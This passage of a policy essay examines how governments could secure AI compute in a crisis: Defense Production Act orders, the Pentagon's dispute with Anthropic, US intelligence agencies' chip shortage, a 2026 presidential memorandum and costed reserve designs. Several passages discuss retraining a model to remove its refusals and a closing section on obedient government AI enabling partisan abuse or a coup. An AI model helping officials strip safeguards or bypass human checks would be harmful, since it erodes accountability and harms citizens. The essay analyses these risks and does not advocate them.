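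The most legally doubtful demand is that a developer retrain its model, although the Pentagon might have needed this to remove the refusals built into Claude. A retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them order products a company doesn't normally make, but Baker finds no clear statement of this in the text. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

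The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a New York magistrate judge refused to order it. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act, so the government would start from a stronger position under that act. But ordering a company to retrain its model would also raise a free-speech question. If a company's choices about how its model behaves are protected expression, an order to reverse them compels the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled whether those choices are protected.

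The law firm Jones Walker describes the February threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety features, and calls it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That description fits a demand for retraining better than a demand for different contract terms, which Rozenshtein thought was more likely.

### Priority by agreement

The government could also arrange priority access to computing before a crisis, without compelling anyone. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Defense Department reach agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure for priority access in a national emergency. As with the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the two sides could agree in advance on the number of chips, the price and the notice period.

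The plan gave no deadline for these agreements, and the Pentagon could sign them without publishing their terms. They would also do little for civilian departments. The recommendation was meant to prepare the military for a major conflict, so the Energy Department would have to ask the Pentagon to share, probably while the Pentagon was dealing with the same closed strait.

The Defense Production Act gives civilian departments another route because it allows voluntary agreements with industry, as Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* notes. Competing companies that join an agreement can plan together for an emergency with some protection from antitrust law. Cloud companies could use one to decide which of them would free up chips, and how quickly.

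The administration may already be using this part of the Act for weapons. In a June 2026 memorandum to Hegseth on munitions and supply chains, Trump found conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Act requires this finding before the government consults industry about a voluntary agreement.

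### Compulsion in a week-long crisis

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a rated order for emergency preparedness can require an answer in as little as six hours. But because refusal can bring criminal penalties, a company that objected would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, so the department might lose the model before it finished the rationing plan.

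The risk is small if the department asks only for chips or ordinary access, since the company would have little to sue over. But companies usually sell those things willingly, so the order would help only when capacity was scarce. A company would resist demands such as removing its restrictions or releasing a model early, and those demands are the most likely to end up in court. After Judge Lin's ruling, a company could also claim retaliation if the order followed a public quarrel.

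The government may get what it wants from a company without winning in court or even issuing an order. Baker observes that holding a power in reserve is sometimes enough leverage to reach an agreement, and Rozenshtein suspected that Hegseth was relying on this. By the time of the ultimatum, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The pressure did not work on Anthropic, which gave up a large customer and, by its own account, billions of dollars in business rather than agree.

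An order also can't compel the willing cooperation that makes a service useful. The company's engineers would have to create accounts, raise usage limits, connect the department's data securely and fix whatever broke. Unlike the staff who helped the COVID-19 consortium, engineers who opposed the order could do everything it required and still be slow to volunteer a fix.

Priority also helps less when many agencies claim it at once. The rules have two levels of rating, and the higher one is for programs that the Pentagon's leadership considers most urgent. In a war, military orders could go ahead of the Energy Department's. Ministries in other countries can't place orders under the Act, and if they buy from American companies, Washington's orders could displace theirs.

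An American department could avoid most of these difficulties by signing an ordinary contract now and asking government lawyers in advance whether its crisis work would qualify for a rating. In a shortage, the order would then only have to move the department up the queue.

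## The chip shortage at US intelligence agencies

A rated order can move a department up the queue for commercial chips, but secret work can run only on the few computers that a government has approved for it. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies were short of such computers. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies on classified networks were struggling to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to fix the shortage, but Congress still had to approve it. The White House was also moving $800 million within the existing budget to get some capacity sooner.

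The story relies on unnamed current and former officials. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesperson, complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not identify any that were wrong. Two weeks later, President Trump told national security agencies to close the gap between the AI models available to the public and those available to their staff. His instruction strongly suggests that CIA analysts could not yet use everything available to an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber.

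### How large the shortage was

The agencies ran AI mainly on classified cloud networks that Amazon operates for them. It was particularly good at finding intercepted messages that analysts had overlooked. But the new models needed much more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two earlier.

Nobody has published the number of chips the agencies wanted. If a Blackwell chip costs $80,000 to install, including its share of the server, building, power supply and cooling, $9 billion would pay for about 112,000 chips. That is around 3 percent of the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. The $800 million would pay for 10,000. Secure buildings probably cost more, so the real numbers could be much lower.

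Even 10,000 Blackwells would have about nine times the capacity of Britain's Isambard-AI, if each Blackwell does the work of five Isambard-AI chips. A crisis team of 20 analysts would need only a tiny fraction of that. Intelligence agencies need far more because they have many more users and use AI to sift enormous quantities of raw material.

The intelligence agencies also have far more money than most ministries. The administration requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence in fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The $9 billion is about 11 percent of that. The agencies could have afforded to start earlier, but they had not set aside enough money in previous years for buildings that could house the new chips.

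### Why money could not fix it quickly

Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell chips in racks of 72 that draw about 120 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as many older server racks. Air can't carry away that much heat, so pumps circulate liquid through plates mounted on the chips. An older data center may have neither the pipes nor a large enough power connection, so an agency can't simply replace its old servers with these racks.

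It also can't easily take over a commercial data center that already has the right equipment. The classified cloud runs in separate buildings with stricter security, and companies can't quickly convert ordinary ones. Even if Congress had approved the money immediately, Amazon and the other providers would have needed a long time to build.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center in the United States takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips. A classified one could well take longer. A building approved in the summer of 2026 would therefore open in 2028 or later, when Grace Blackwell would be about three years old. Nvidia releases a new chip about once a year, so the building's designers have to plan for chips whose designs aren't finished.

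The federal budget adds more delay. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the government plans its spending "years ahead of execution," according to the *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now also calls itself. To have Blackwell chips in 2026, officials would have had to request suitable buildings around 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. This makes the shortage more understandable, but the next one will be just as hard to foresee.

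The agencies could do some work on their unclassified networks, which use the same commercial data centers as everyone else, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. Even if no one uploaded a secret document, a series of questions about one shipping company could reveal whom an agency is watching.

The agencies also gained little when the commercial market loosened in November, because none of the spare servers were on a top-secret network. A government can therefore be short of computing on its classified networks even when there is a surplus elsewhere.

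### What Amazon is adding

Amazon opened its first top-secret cloud region (a group of data centers in one area) for the CIA in 2014. In 2025, it announced its second region for work at the lower "secret" level, which gives agencies a backup if the first fails.

That November, Amazon also announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in government computing. It planned to start building in 2026 and to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret and secret regions and GovCloud, which is for sensitive but mostly unclassified work. At about 150 kilowatts per rack, including cooling, that would power roughly 600,000 Blackwells, several times what the $9 billion might buy. But Amazon didn't say when it would reach the full amount or how much of it would be top-secret, and some of the space will presumably hold Amazon's own Trainium chips.

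Amazon has also offered federal agencies up to $1 billion in credits through 2028, under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The credits reduce what agencies pay to move older systems to Amazon's cloud and train staff, but they don't reserve any chips.

The intelligence agencies depend on Amazon for computing, but a top-secret region, unlike an ordinary cloud, is closed to commercial customers, so nobody outside the government can crowd the agencies out. The agencies may still have to compete with one another for capacity. If a war began, the CIA, the NSA and military intelligence would all want the same machines, and somebody would have to decide whose work came first.

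### The NSA keeps Claude

One way around the shortage was to use a model that didn't need the new chips. Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on Blackwells but can also run on the previous generation of chips. Although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to continue using an advanced Anthropic model.

In May, Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract to make this arrangement last. The contract would keep the model away from Americans' data and omit the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had demanded. Officials said the NSA and CIA could accept Anthropic's condition because they already face strict legal limits on collecting intelligence about Americans. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

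Anthropic was therefore about to get much of what it had asked for on surveillance from the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, a few months after losing the Pentagon as a customer. The chip shortage probably improved Anthropic's bargaining position, because the newest ChatGPT wouldn't run on most of the agencies' chips. OpenAI's Pentagon contract also didn't cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate agreement with OpenAI.

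A ministry preparing for a crisis could run into the same problem if one office buys the chips and another licenses the model. It should test its backup model on the machine that would run it, well before it needs either.

### Trump's memorandum on national security AI

On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. Much of the new memorandum concerns the dependence that the shortage and the Anthropic dispute exposed.

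Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can enforce this "through contractual clauses or other means."

A contract can forbid a developer to switch off or replace a model that it serves over the internet, but the developer would still be able to do so. It loses that ability only if the agency holds the model's weights on an isolated network, as Los Alamos does. If Amazon owns the network, Amazon can still turn off the machines, so the agency needs an agreement with Amazon as well.

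The rule doesn't require a developer to supply its next model, and neither do OpenAI's published terms for Los Alamos. Civilian departments might still want to copy the rule's part about model changes. If a developer updated the model without notice halfway through the energy ministry's week, the ministry could no longer rely on its earlier tests to judge which answers to trust.

Trump also told agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a banned developer couldn't return through another company's contract. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, for reasons such as an urgent operation or testing, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

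The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but the dispute is an obvious background to this clause. How the clause would apply to the NSA's contract is less clear. Officials could interpret a limit on using Americans' data as a company preventing the use of its system, or merely as a promise to obey existing law. If they took the first view, the NSA might have to rely on a waiver that expires after a year.

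The policies that companies must respect are also broad, covering censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance as well as reliability and control. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The main risk to the supply of AI is that an agency might cut off a company when the agency has few alternatives.

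Trump tried to reduce that risk by telling agencies to bring in the best models quickly from several vendors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* notes that the Pentagon had reached agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. But adding vendors does not add chips, so if all eight companies' models run in the same few data centers, an agency may have to wait for a machine whichever developer it chooses.

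### A roadmap and a reserve of people

In the memorandum, Trump responded to the chip shortage by giving his science adviser and his budget director 90 days, until September 3, to write a roadmap for getting all national security agencies enough advanced computing. He wanted it to include new high-security AI facilities and a test range where agencies could try out AI systems. The facilities and the test range depend on funding from Congress.

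A second memorandum, signed a week later, coordinates the security of classified systems with the roadmap. It also directs the committee that sets those systems' rules to ask cloud companies for security baselines, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Settling such rules early could save time, because a company that learns them after construction has begun may have to rebuild.

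The White House doesn't seem to have published the roadmap by early December, but its officials may still have met the deadline. Trump mentioned publication in his instructions on AI security practices and testing methods but not in those on the roadmap, and it would be odd to publish a list of planned secret data centers. Even if officials finished the roadmap on time and funding followed immediately, the first new facility would not be ready until autumn 2028 on a typical construction schedule.

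Finding sites for secure data centers may also get harder. Military bases are natural places for them, but Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House's defense spending bill would require more scrutiny of proposals to build there.

The strategic reserve in the memorandum consists of people. Trump gave the government's personnel office 120 days to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government who would help federal agencies with AI and national security when needed.

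This could be quite valuable, given how much the COVID-19 consortium depended on specialist staff. But an expert can't do much on a classified network without a security clearance and an account, and clearances can take months. Many of the best candidates also work for companies that sell AI to the government. The memorandum leaves open how the reserve would handle clearances, conflicts of interest, pay and training exercises.

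The Senate intelligence committee's bill for fiscal 2027 includes a fellowship that would build expertise by sending intelligence staff to technology companies and then bringing them back. Since the fellows already work for intelligence agencies, they could start much sooner in a crisis than outside experts.

The same bill could leave the agencies with fewer models. It would extend an existing ban on Chinese products in national security systems to more companies, possibly including some that make strong open-weight models. The agencies could otherwise run those models on older chips as a fallback.

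### Whether Congress approved the $9 billion

On June 24, the administration asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion for fiscal 2026, much of it connected with the war in Iran. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) includes $67.1 billion for the Pentagon but no line item for chips for intelligence agencies.

Hegseth's statement to senators a month later helps narrow down where they might be. He listed "advanced computing" with drones, satellites and cyber defense in an $11.6 billion item. That amount is almost exactly the sum of three lines in the June letter: $5.1 billion for cybersecurity and autonomy, $2.4 billion for drones and $4 billion for space systems. Only the cybersecurity and autonomy line seems likely to cover computing, and it is too small to include $9 billion.

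The letter also requests $12.1 billion for "other classified programs," which is enough to cover the chips. If the chips are in this request at all, they are probably under that item, but nothing public confirms it. They might instead be in the regular intelligence budget, which is mostly secret.

Hegseth presented the request as urgent, but CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* notes that agencies sometimes use such requests for items that didn't make it into the regular budget. The data center would open in 2028 and has little to do with the 2026 war, but the shortage it would relieve was real.

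McDaniel's *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (2026) reported that the House passed a budget blueprint on July 22 to unlock money for the Iran war. AP's *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026) reported that Republicans won the vote narrowly and that the plan's future in the Senate was uncertain. Such a blueprint allows Congress to write a later bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority, but it doesn't provide money itself.

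Nothing made public since then seems to show that Congress approved the $9 billion. It could have done so without announcing it, because the intelligence committee keeps its spending tables in a classified annex. The committee's public report describes eleven AI provisions, on subjects such as labeling AI output used in choosing targets and sharing threat information with developers, but none on buying computing power. The agencies have not announced what, if anything, the $800 million has bought so far.

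### What civilian departments have

Trump's memorandum covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems or "otherwise serve a national security role." The Energy Department is helping to write the roadmap and certainly qualifies because of its nuclear weapons work. Its fuel analysts could argue that a diesel shortage caused by fighting in a strait is a national security matter. The Labor Department would have a harder time making that case for a wave of layoffs.

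The June request has no identifiable money for civilian AI computing. The Energy Department's $768 million is for nuclear security and classified work. The GSA's $600 million includes $300 million for elevators and related repairs in more than 45 federal buildings. A rack of 72 Blackwells would cost about $6 million at $80,000 per chip, or 2 percent of that $300 million. By the most demanding estimate for Isambard-AI, a rack could supply three crisis teams of 20 analysts, although the department would also need engineers and a liquid-cooled room.

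A civilian department could afford a small reserve, but probably lacks one because no official has the job of asking for it. Even the intelligence agencies, which had a large budget, a clear need and the White House's attention, noticed their chip shortage late.

For everyday work, civilian departments may have been better off than the CIA in the spring of 2026. They can buy commercial AI services, which get new chips and models first. In August 2025, the GSA arranged for federal agencies to buy ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Departments can also use Amazon's credits. But a discount gives them no priority during a shortage, and the developer can raise the price when the offer ends.

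Their advantage also disappears when the analysis involves classified information. To forecast how long the strait will stay closed, the Energy Department would want intelligence about the fighting. It couldn't put that intelligence into a commercial service, so its analysts would need accounts on a classified network, where they would compete with the CIA and the NSA for scarce chips.

### What Congress has

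Congress isn't part of the executive branch, and Trump's memorandum gives it no access to the new facilities. Congress has commercial tools instead. In September 2025, the House announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for its staff. Copilot is useful for summarizing a bill, but Microsoft decides how much computing capacity to provide for it.

Congress could ask an executive agency for computer time, but its committees would then be using computers controlled by the administration to examine the administration's spending. Congress could avoid this by having its own small computer, perhaps shared by the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service. That computer would need to handle classified material if committees wanted to examine intelligence spending.

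Such a machine might help analyze the June request. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) raised the question of whether the Pentagon was asking twice for the same things, since its $1.5 trillion budget for 2027 also covered munitions and industrial capacity. An AI system could compare thousands of budget lines in an afternoon, but the analysts found that the letter and its attachments lacked the detail to answer the question. They would need the Pentagon's justification for each item before more computing power could help.

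## Proposals for reserved AI capacity

On May 26, 2026, four days after The New York Times reported the intelligence agencies' chip shortage, OpenAI asked Congress for a lasting remedy. In a letter to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers, Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, argued for "strategic compute," meaning chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that are ready before the government needs them. Lehane wrote that the supply should be secure and under government control, and that the government should be able to replace the hardware as it ages.

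Lehane wanted more than a one-time payment, because models improve within months while data centers take much longer to build. But the letter leaves Congress and the administration to decide the sum, the number of chips and which agency would run the reserve. Most of the letter concerns national security, especially cyberattacks. It mentions civilian uses only in passing, as "national decision-making" and "public purpose." Diesel rationing could fit either phrase, but an energy department would have no particular claim to the chips.

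### How far the oil comparison goes

Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the United States stores in case of a supply disruption, but grants that there are "distinctions." A 2021 Scientific American article made the same comparison for supercomputers.

AI chips, like supercomputers, are an imperfect reserve because they age and their unused time cannot be saved for a crisis. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, spreads the cost of an AI data center over four years. On that schedule, $80 million worth of chips loses $20 million in value every year, whether or not anyone uses them.

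A government can store finished analysis, which resembles a fuel reserve more than idle chips do. In a quiet month, the energy ministry could use its chips to draft plans for a closed strait, a refinery fire and a very cold winter, and its analysts could check them without hurrying. The figures for fuel stocks would soon be out of date, but the legal research and the lessons of earlier shortages would remain useful for years.

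Releasing oil also helps everyone who buys fuel, because it adds to the supply. A compute reserve would serve only officials, and if the government took over chips that other people were renting, less computing would be left for everyone else. The comparison works best for timing, since a government has to arrange either kind of reserve before an emergency.

### OpenAI's interest in a reserve

OpenAI would probably make money from a government's strategic compute, because the government would want to run frontier models on it. Lehane's example of success is Venado, which runs OpenAI's o3. The company might also supply the computing. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned selling computing capacity as one way to pay for OpenAI's expansion, according to CIOL (2025). The company was then planning about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over eight years and expected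 to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion.

Altman had raised the idea of a reserve just after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) recounts that critics quickly attacked her remark and the company then clarified it. The next day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted such guarantees. In the same post, he argued for a "strategic national reserve of computing power," according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. PC Gamer reported that he added that the reserve should benefit the government, not private companies.

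Those two aims are hard to separate. Altman could imagine governments buying a lot of computing power and deciding how to use it, and a builder with a government's promise to buy can borrow at a lower interest rate, much as it could with a loan guarantee. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects to hit $20 billion in annual revenue* (2025) placed OpenAI's requests "somewhere between 'no subsidies' and targeted industrial policy." The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, wants the federal government to state clearly that it will not tolerate a bailout of the industry. A reserve could become a bailout if officials bought surplus servers at boom prices, and companies with unsold servers in late 2026 have a reason to suggest such a purchase. Competitive bids at current rental prices would reduce that risk.

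Still, the officials who spoke to The New York Times described the shortage before OpenAI did, and a think tank had proposed a remedy two months before Lehane wrote.

### Who else has proposed one

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, made that earlier proposal. Congress would direct the Energy Department and the Pentagon to work with the big cloud companies to build or convert data centers for classified work, with capacity equal to at least 100,000 H100s. IFP estimated in 2024 that an H100 and its share of a data center cost about $45,000, so this capacity would cost about $4.5 billion, not counting any extra security.

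The military had little computing power for classified AI work to start with. Mahmood reports that in 2025 the US command responsible for the Middle East acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work, and its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much on a classified network. The target for building the new centers is perhaps 18 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that OpenAI switched on the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, so the target is possible, though a building for top-secret work has to meet more requirements. The centers would serve the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with classified work, so an energy analyst who uses only public data would have no reason to work there.

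The closest proposal from AI safety writers is in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*. Forethought wants someone to set up "automated macrostrategy," meaning research by AI on the largest strategic questions that very advanced AI will raise. It recommends getting computing providers to commit now to renting out future capacity, and AI companies to commit to giving priority access to future models. It also says the project should be willing to spend far more than $100 million on inference. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of inference a day, and at that rate $100 million would supply 100 analysts for over a year.

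The capacity would belong to a research project, though Forethought also suggests asking decision-makers to agree in advance to draw on the project's results where appropriate. In an earlier Forethought essay, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt urged people to persuade governments and AI companies to spend compute on tools such as forecasting, but did not propose reserving any.

Legislators have mostly used "reserve" to mean shared public computing, not capacity set aside for AI-assisted policy analysis. Nagar and Eaves use the phrase "public AI compute reserve" for California's CalCompute plan and similar projects, such as New York's Empire AI, which gives the state's leading universities shared access to computers. China has gone further with its National Integrated Computing Power Network, launched in 2021 to direct computing across the country to the most valuable uses. That might make capacity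 easier to redirect in an emergency, but the core users are universities and companies.

There are few proposals for reserved inference, and nobody seems to have published a detailed one for civilian policy analysis. A government that wanted such a reserve would have to combine parts of these plans and the 2021 blueprint. It could do so in at least four ways.

### A thousand chips, idle or on loan

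The most obvious reserve is a locked room of government-owned chips waiting for an emergency. By IFP's estimate, an H100 cost $11,250 a year over its four years, and the electricity to run it added about 5 percent. Newer Blackwell chips cost more. At $80,000 each, the same assumption as for the intelligence agencies' chips, a thousand would cost:

- $20 million a year for the chips and their share of the data center
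- about $1 million a year for electricity if they ran all the time, and very little if they were off
- $2 million a year for eight engineers at $250,000 each, roughly the top of the federal pay scale

The idle room therefore costs about $22 million a year. If the government needs it for four weeks of the year, each week of use costs about $5.5 million.

Renting would cost far less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center full of Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, based on their figures for Abilene, so such a site has about 50,000 chips, each earning around $4,000 a month. Renting a thousand chips would cost about $48 million a year, or $0.9 million a week. Rents have fallen since that estimate in June.

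Now suppose a research center uses the same thousand chips and hands them over in an emergency. Running them all year takes the full $1 million of electricity, and helping the researchers takes perhaps four more engineers, so the total rises to $24 million, or $24,000 per chip. On the 2021 blueprint's principle, the government would buy the center enough extra chips to make up for the interruption. If emergencies take four weeks a year, the center needs:

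1,000 × 52 ÷ 48 ≈ 1,083 chips

The 83 extra chips cost about $2 million a year. If the research center was going to buy the first thousand anyway, the government gets its reserve for $2 million instead of $22 million, and researchers can use the extra chips in years when the government doesn't need them.

The interruption itself wastes little computing. Long jobs save their progress at intervals. If they save every hour, a sudden stop loses an average of half an hour of work per chip. For a thousand chips, that is 500 chip-hours, worth about $1,400. The researchers would mind the four-week delay much more, particularly if it made them miss a deadline.

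The idle room would be faster for its extra $20 million. With a model already loaded, it could answer the first question within minutes. The research center might need an hour or two to save its users' work and load a model, and much longer if the ministry had no accounts or permission to put its data there. The idle room might also get better models, since a developer would be more willing to put its weights in a closed government building than on a machine with outside users. Without a developer's agreement to provide weights, either site would have to run open-weight models.

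The idle room would probably fail through neglect. Its software would go out of date, or a budget office would close it after three years of disuse. An agency's routine work might also gradually take up all its capacity. The research center's chips would stay in working order, but someone would have to order the handover. The center's director would be tempted to delay, because the handover would immediately anger researchers and the analysis might not help. Naming an official who can give the order and practicing the handover once a year would make delay less likely.

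Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that the United States has 70 to 80 million computers with AI chips that sit idle for most of the day. They propose sending easy questions to these machines and hard ones to data centers, which they calculate would raise national inference capacity by 30 to 40 percent. In a study they cite, small models correctly answered 88.7 percent of ordinary one-off questions. A ministry could use its own office laptops this way to translate reports or shorten emails when commercial services were overloaded, but it could not rely on a laptop to turn several hundred pages of conflicting reports on fuel stocks into a sound rationing plan.

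### An option on commercial capacity

A government could also pay a company for the right to take over a thousand chips at short notice. Suppose it pays a yearly fee of 10 percent of the chips' normal yearly rent, or $4.8 million, plus the normal rent for any weeks it uses them. Including four engineers to install and test models, it would spend about $5.8 million in a quiet year and $9.5 million in a year with a four-week emergency. Keeping its own chips idle would be cheaper only if emergencies totaled more than about 17 weeks a year. The 10 percent is a guess, and a company might ask for much more during a shortage.

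The cloud company would need perhaps a day to free the chips. Cloud providers already sell some capacity at a discount to customers who accept sudden interruption, so they have the software to reclaim chips quickly. If the government signs with a developer instead of a cloud company, it can get a frontier model as well as the chips, but it depends on that developer's terms and continued goodwill.

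The contract could fail in the shortage it was meant for. If rents tripled, the company could earn an extra $7.4 million by renting the thousand chips to someone else for the four weeks. If the contract only made it refund the $4.8 million fee, it would still profit from breaking the contract. The penalty has to exceed what the company could gain, and a penalty that large will raise the fee. An American department could also back up its contract with a rated order under the Defense Production Act.

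Davies and Vipra warn that paying for access to commercial computing can subsidize the companies that already dominate the market. A government could reduce this risk by inviting smaller cloud companies to bid and splitting the contract among several of them, which would also protect the government if one of them went bankrupt.

A government might be able to pay the reservation fee with faster permits instead of money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million over its life. They advise governments against subsidizing the industry and suggest offering faster approvals in return for commitments, such as investing in the grid. IFP would similarly trade faster permits for better security. Neither proposal includes reserved capacity, but a government could add it to the commitments. The right to a thousand of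 the site's 50,000 chips, at $4.8 million a year for twelve years, is worth about $58 million. That is about a third of the estimated cost of a three-month delay, so a developer should be willing to grant it in return for getting its permits three months early. This works only where officials can shorten the wait, and they should not do so by skipping checks that protect the neighbors.

### A service that runs all year

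The fourth possibility is a small civilian office that does AI-assisted analysis for several ministries every day and expands in a crisis. It might own 100 chips and hold an option on another 900. With 20 staff, at the same $250,000 each, it would cost about $11.4 million in a quiet year and $14.7 million in a year with a four-week emergency. If it could instead recall the 900 chips from a research center, it would cost about $9 million in either case.

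| | Idle chips | Research chips on recall | Commercial option | Year-round service with an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in a quiet year | $22 million | $2 million | $5.8 million | $11.4 million |
| Cost with a four-week emergency | $22 million | $2 million | $9.5 million | $14.7 million |
| First answer | Minutes | Hours | About a day | Minutes |
| Full capacity | Minutes | Hours | About a day | About a day |
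| Models | Open-weight, or closed by agreement | Open-weight | Either | Open-weight on its own chips, either on the rest |

The comparison makes the research machine look better than it is, because its $2 million doesn't cover any policy staff. The service's 20 people would know the ministries' data and the model's usual mistakes before the crisis began. In ordinary months they could update fuel forecasts, review evidence, test new models on past decisions, and write plans that would stay useful. When the strait closed, the energy ministry would already have accounts and a tested model, and could start work that morning while it waited for the extra chips.

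The office would run an open-weight model on its own chips, so no developer could stop its basic work. It could buy access to a better closed model for the hardest questions and for material that is not secret. If the closed model's developer raised its price or withdrew, the quality of the office's work would fall somewhat, but the work could continue.

If the reserve succeeded, ministries could also bring it so many consultation responses to sort that its staff would have no time to rehearse for emergencies such as a fuel crisis. It would need a rule that sets aside some staff time for preparation, and a list of the routine work it would drop on the first day of an emergency. It would also need to be independent of any single ministry, or the controlling ministry's questions would tend to come first.

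### Old models and busy officials

A reserve's models can become outdated in any of these designs, but this is most likely in the idle room, where nobody works with them from week to week. Open-weight models are easy to replace every few months. The government could also replace a quarter of the chips each year, so that none was more than four years old. This would cost $20 million a year, the same on average as replacing all thousand every four years, but engineers would have to support several generations of chips together. Old chips would still be useful for fuel analysis, and would become a serious limitation only if the best new models no longer fit on them.

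The lack of skilled people is harder to fix, and a thousand chips will do little for a ministry whose analysts have never used them for real work. Mahmood reports that most federal technical staff cannot earn more than $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry makes over $500,000. Training has not reached many officials. A government course on buying AI had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, although the Pentagon alone has 186,000 procurement staff.

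Some help may come from the US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office announced in December 2025. The office plans to place cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies for a year or two, with teams of 30 to 40 at most large agencies. Mahmood also proposes a reserve version, whose members would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. They would be most useful in a week-long crisis if they had already spent some of their service days working with the ministry's data.

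Even skilled officials may be too busy to use the output. A minister deciding on rationing might read two pages, so analysts have to reduce a hundred AI reports to the few findings that could change the decision. With a reserve, they can spend less time on first drafts and more on choosing those findings.

### An executive with its own AI labor

A reserve that works well could also make it easier for leaders to abuse power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that government accountability depends partly on officials and soldiers who refuse or delay unlawful orders. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something much worse. If AI systems do more of the work, a leader has fewer people to persuade, which Forethought thinks could gradually weaken checks and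 balances and, at the extreme, enable a coup. Making AI more reliably obedient would not help, because an obedient AI would also obey the leader of a coup.

Suppose an energy minister wanted to cut diesel supplies first in districts that vote for the opposition. Today the minister would need civil servants to draw up the list and lawyers to justify it, and any of them might object or call a journalist. With an AI system, two loyal aides could produce the list and a respectable technical explanation within hours.

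Several features that make a reserve dependable also make it easier to abuse. If the government holds the weights on its own machine, the developer can't cut off access, whether over a policy dispute or to stop abuse. The government can also retrain a model that refuses its requests. A commercial service would be only a modest check on abuse, however. As Forethought points out, government contracts often forbid the company to retain any data, so it may never learn what officials asked.

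In the United States, a thousand chips for civilian analysis would add little to this danger, because the president already controls the much larger AI resources of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Forethought is mainly concerned with military, police and surveillance uses. The risk grows if a civilian reserve is large, secret and open to anything the executive calls a public purpose. The law creating the reserve could limit it to analysis and bar its use for watching individuals, choosing people to prosecute or helping a political campaign.

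A more ordinary problem is likely even if nobody breaks the law. On a Friday, the ministry could send the legislature 2,000 pages of polished analysis supporting its rationing plan and ask for a vote on Monday. Legislators without similar AI help would have to take most of it on trust.

### Shares for legislatures, auditors and courts

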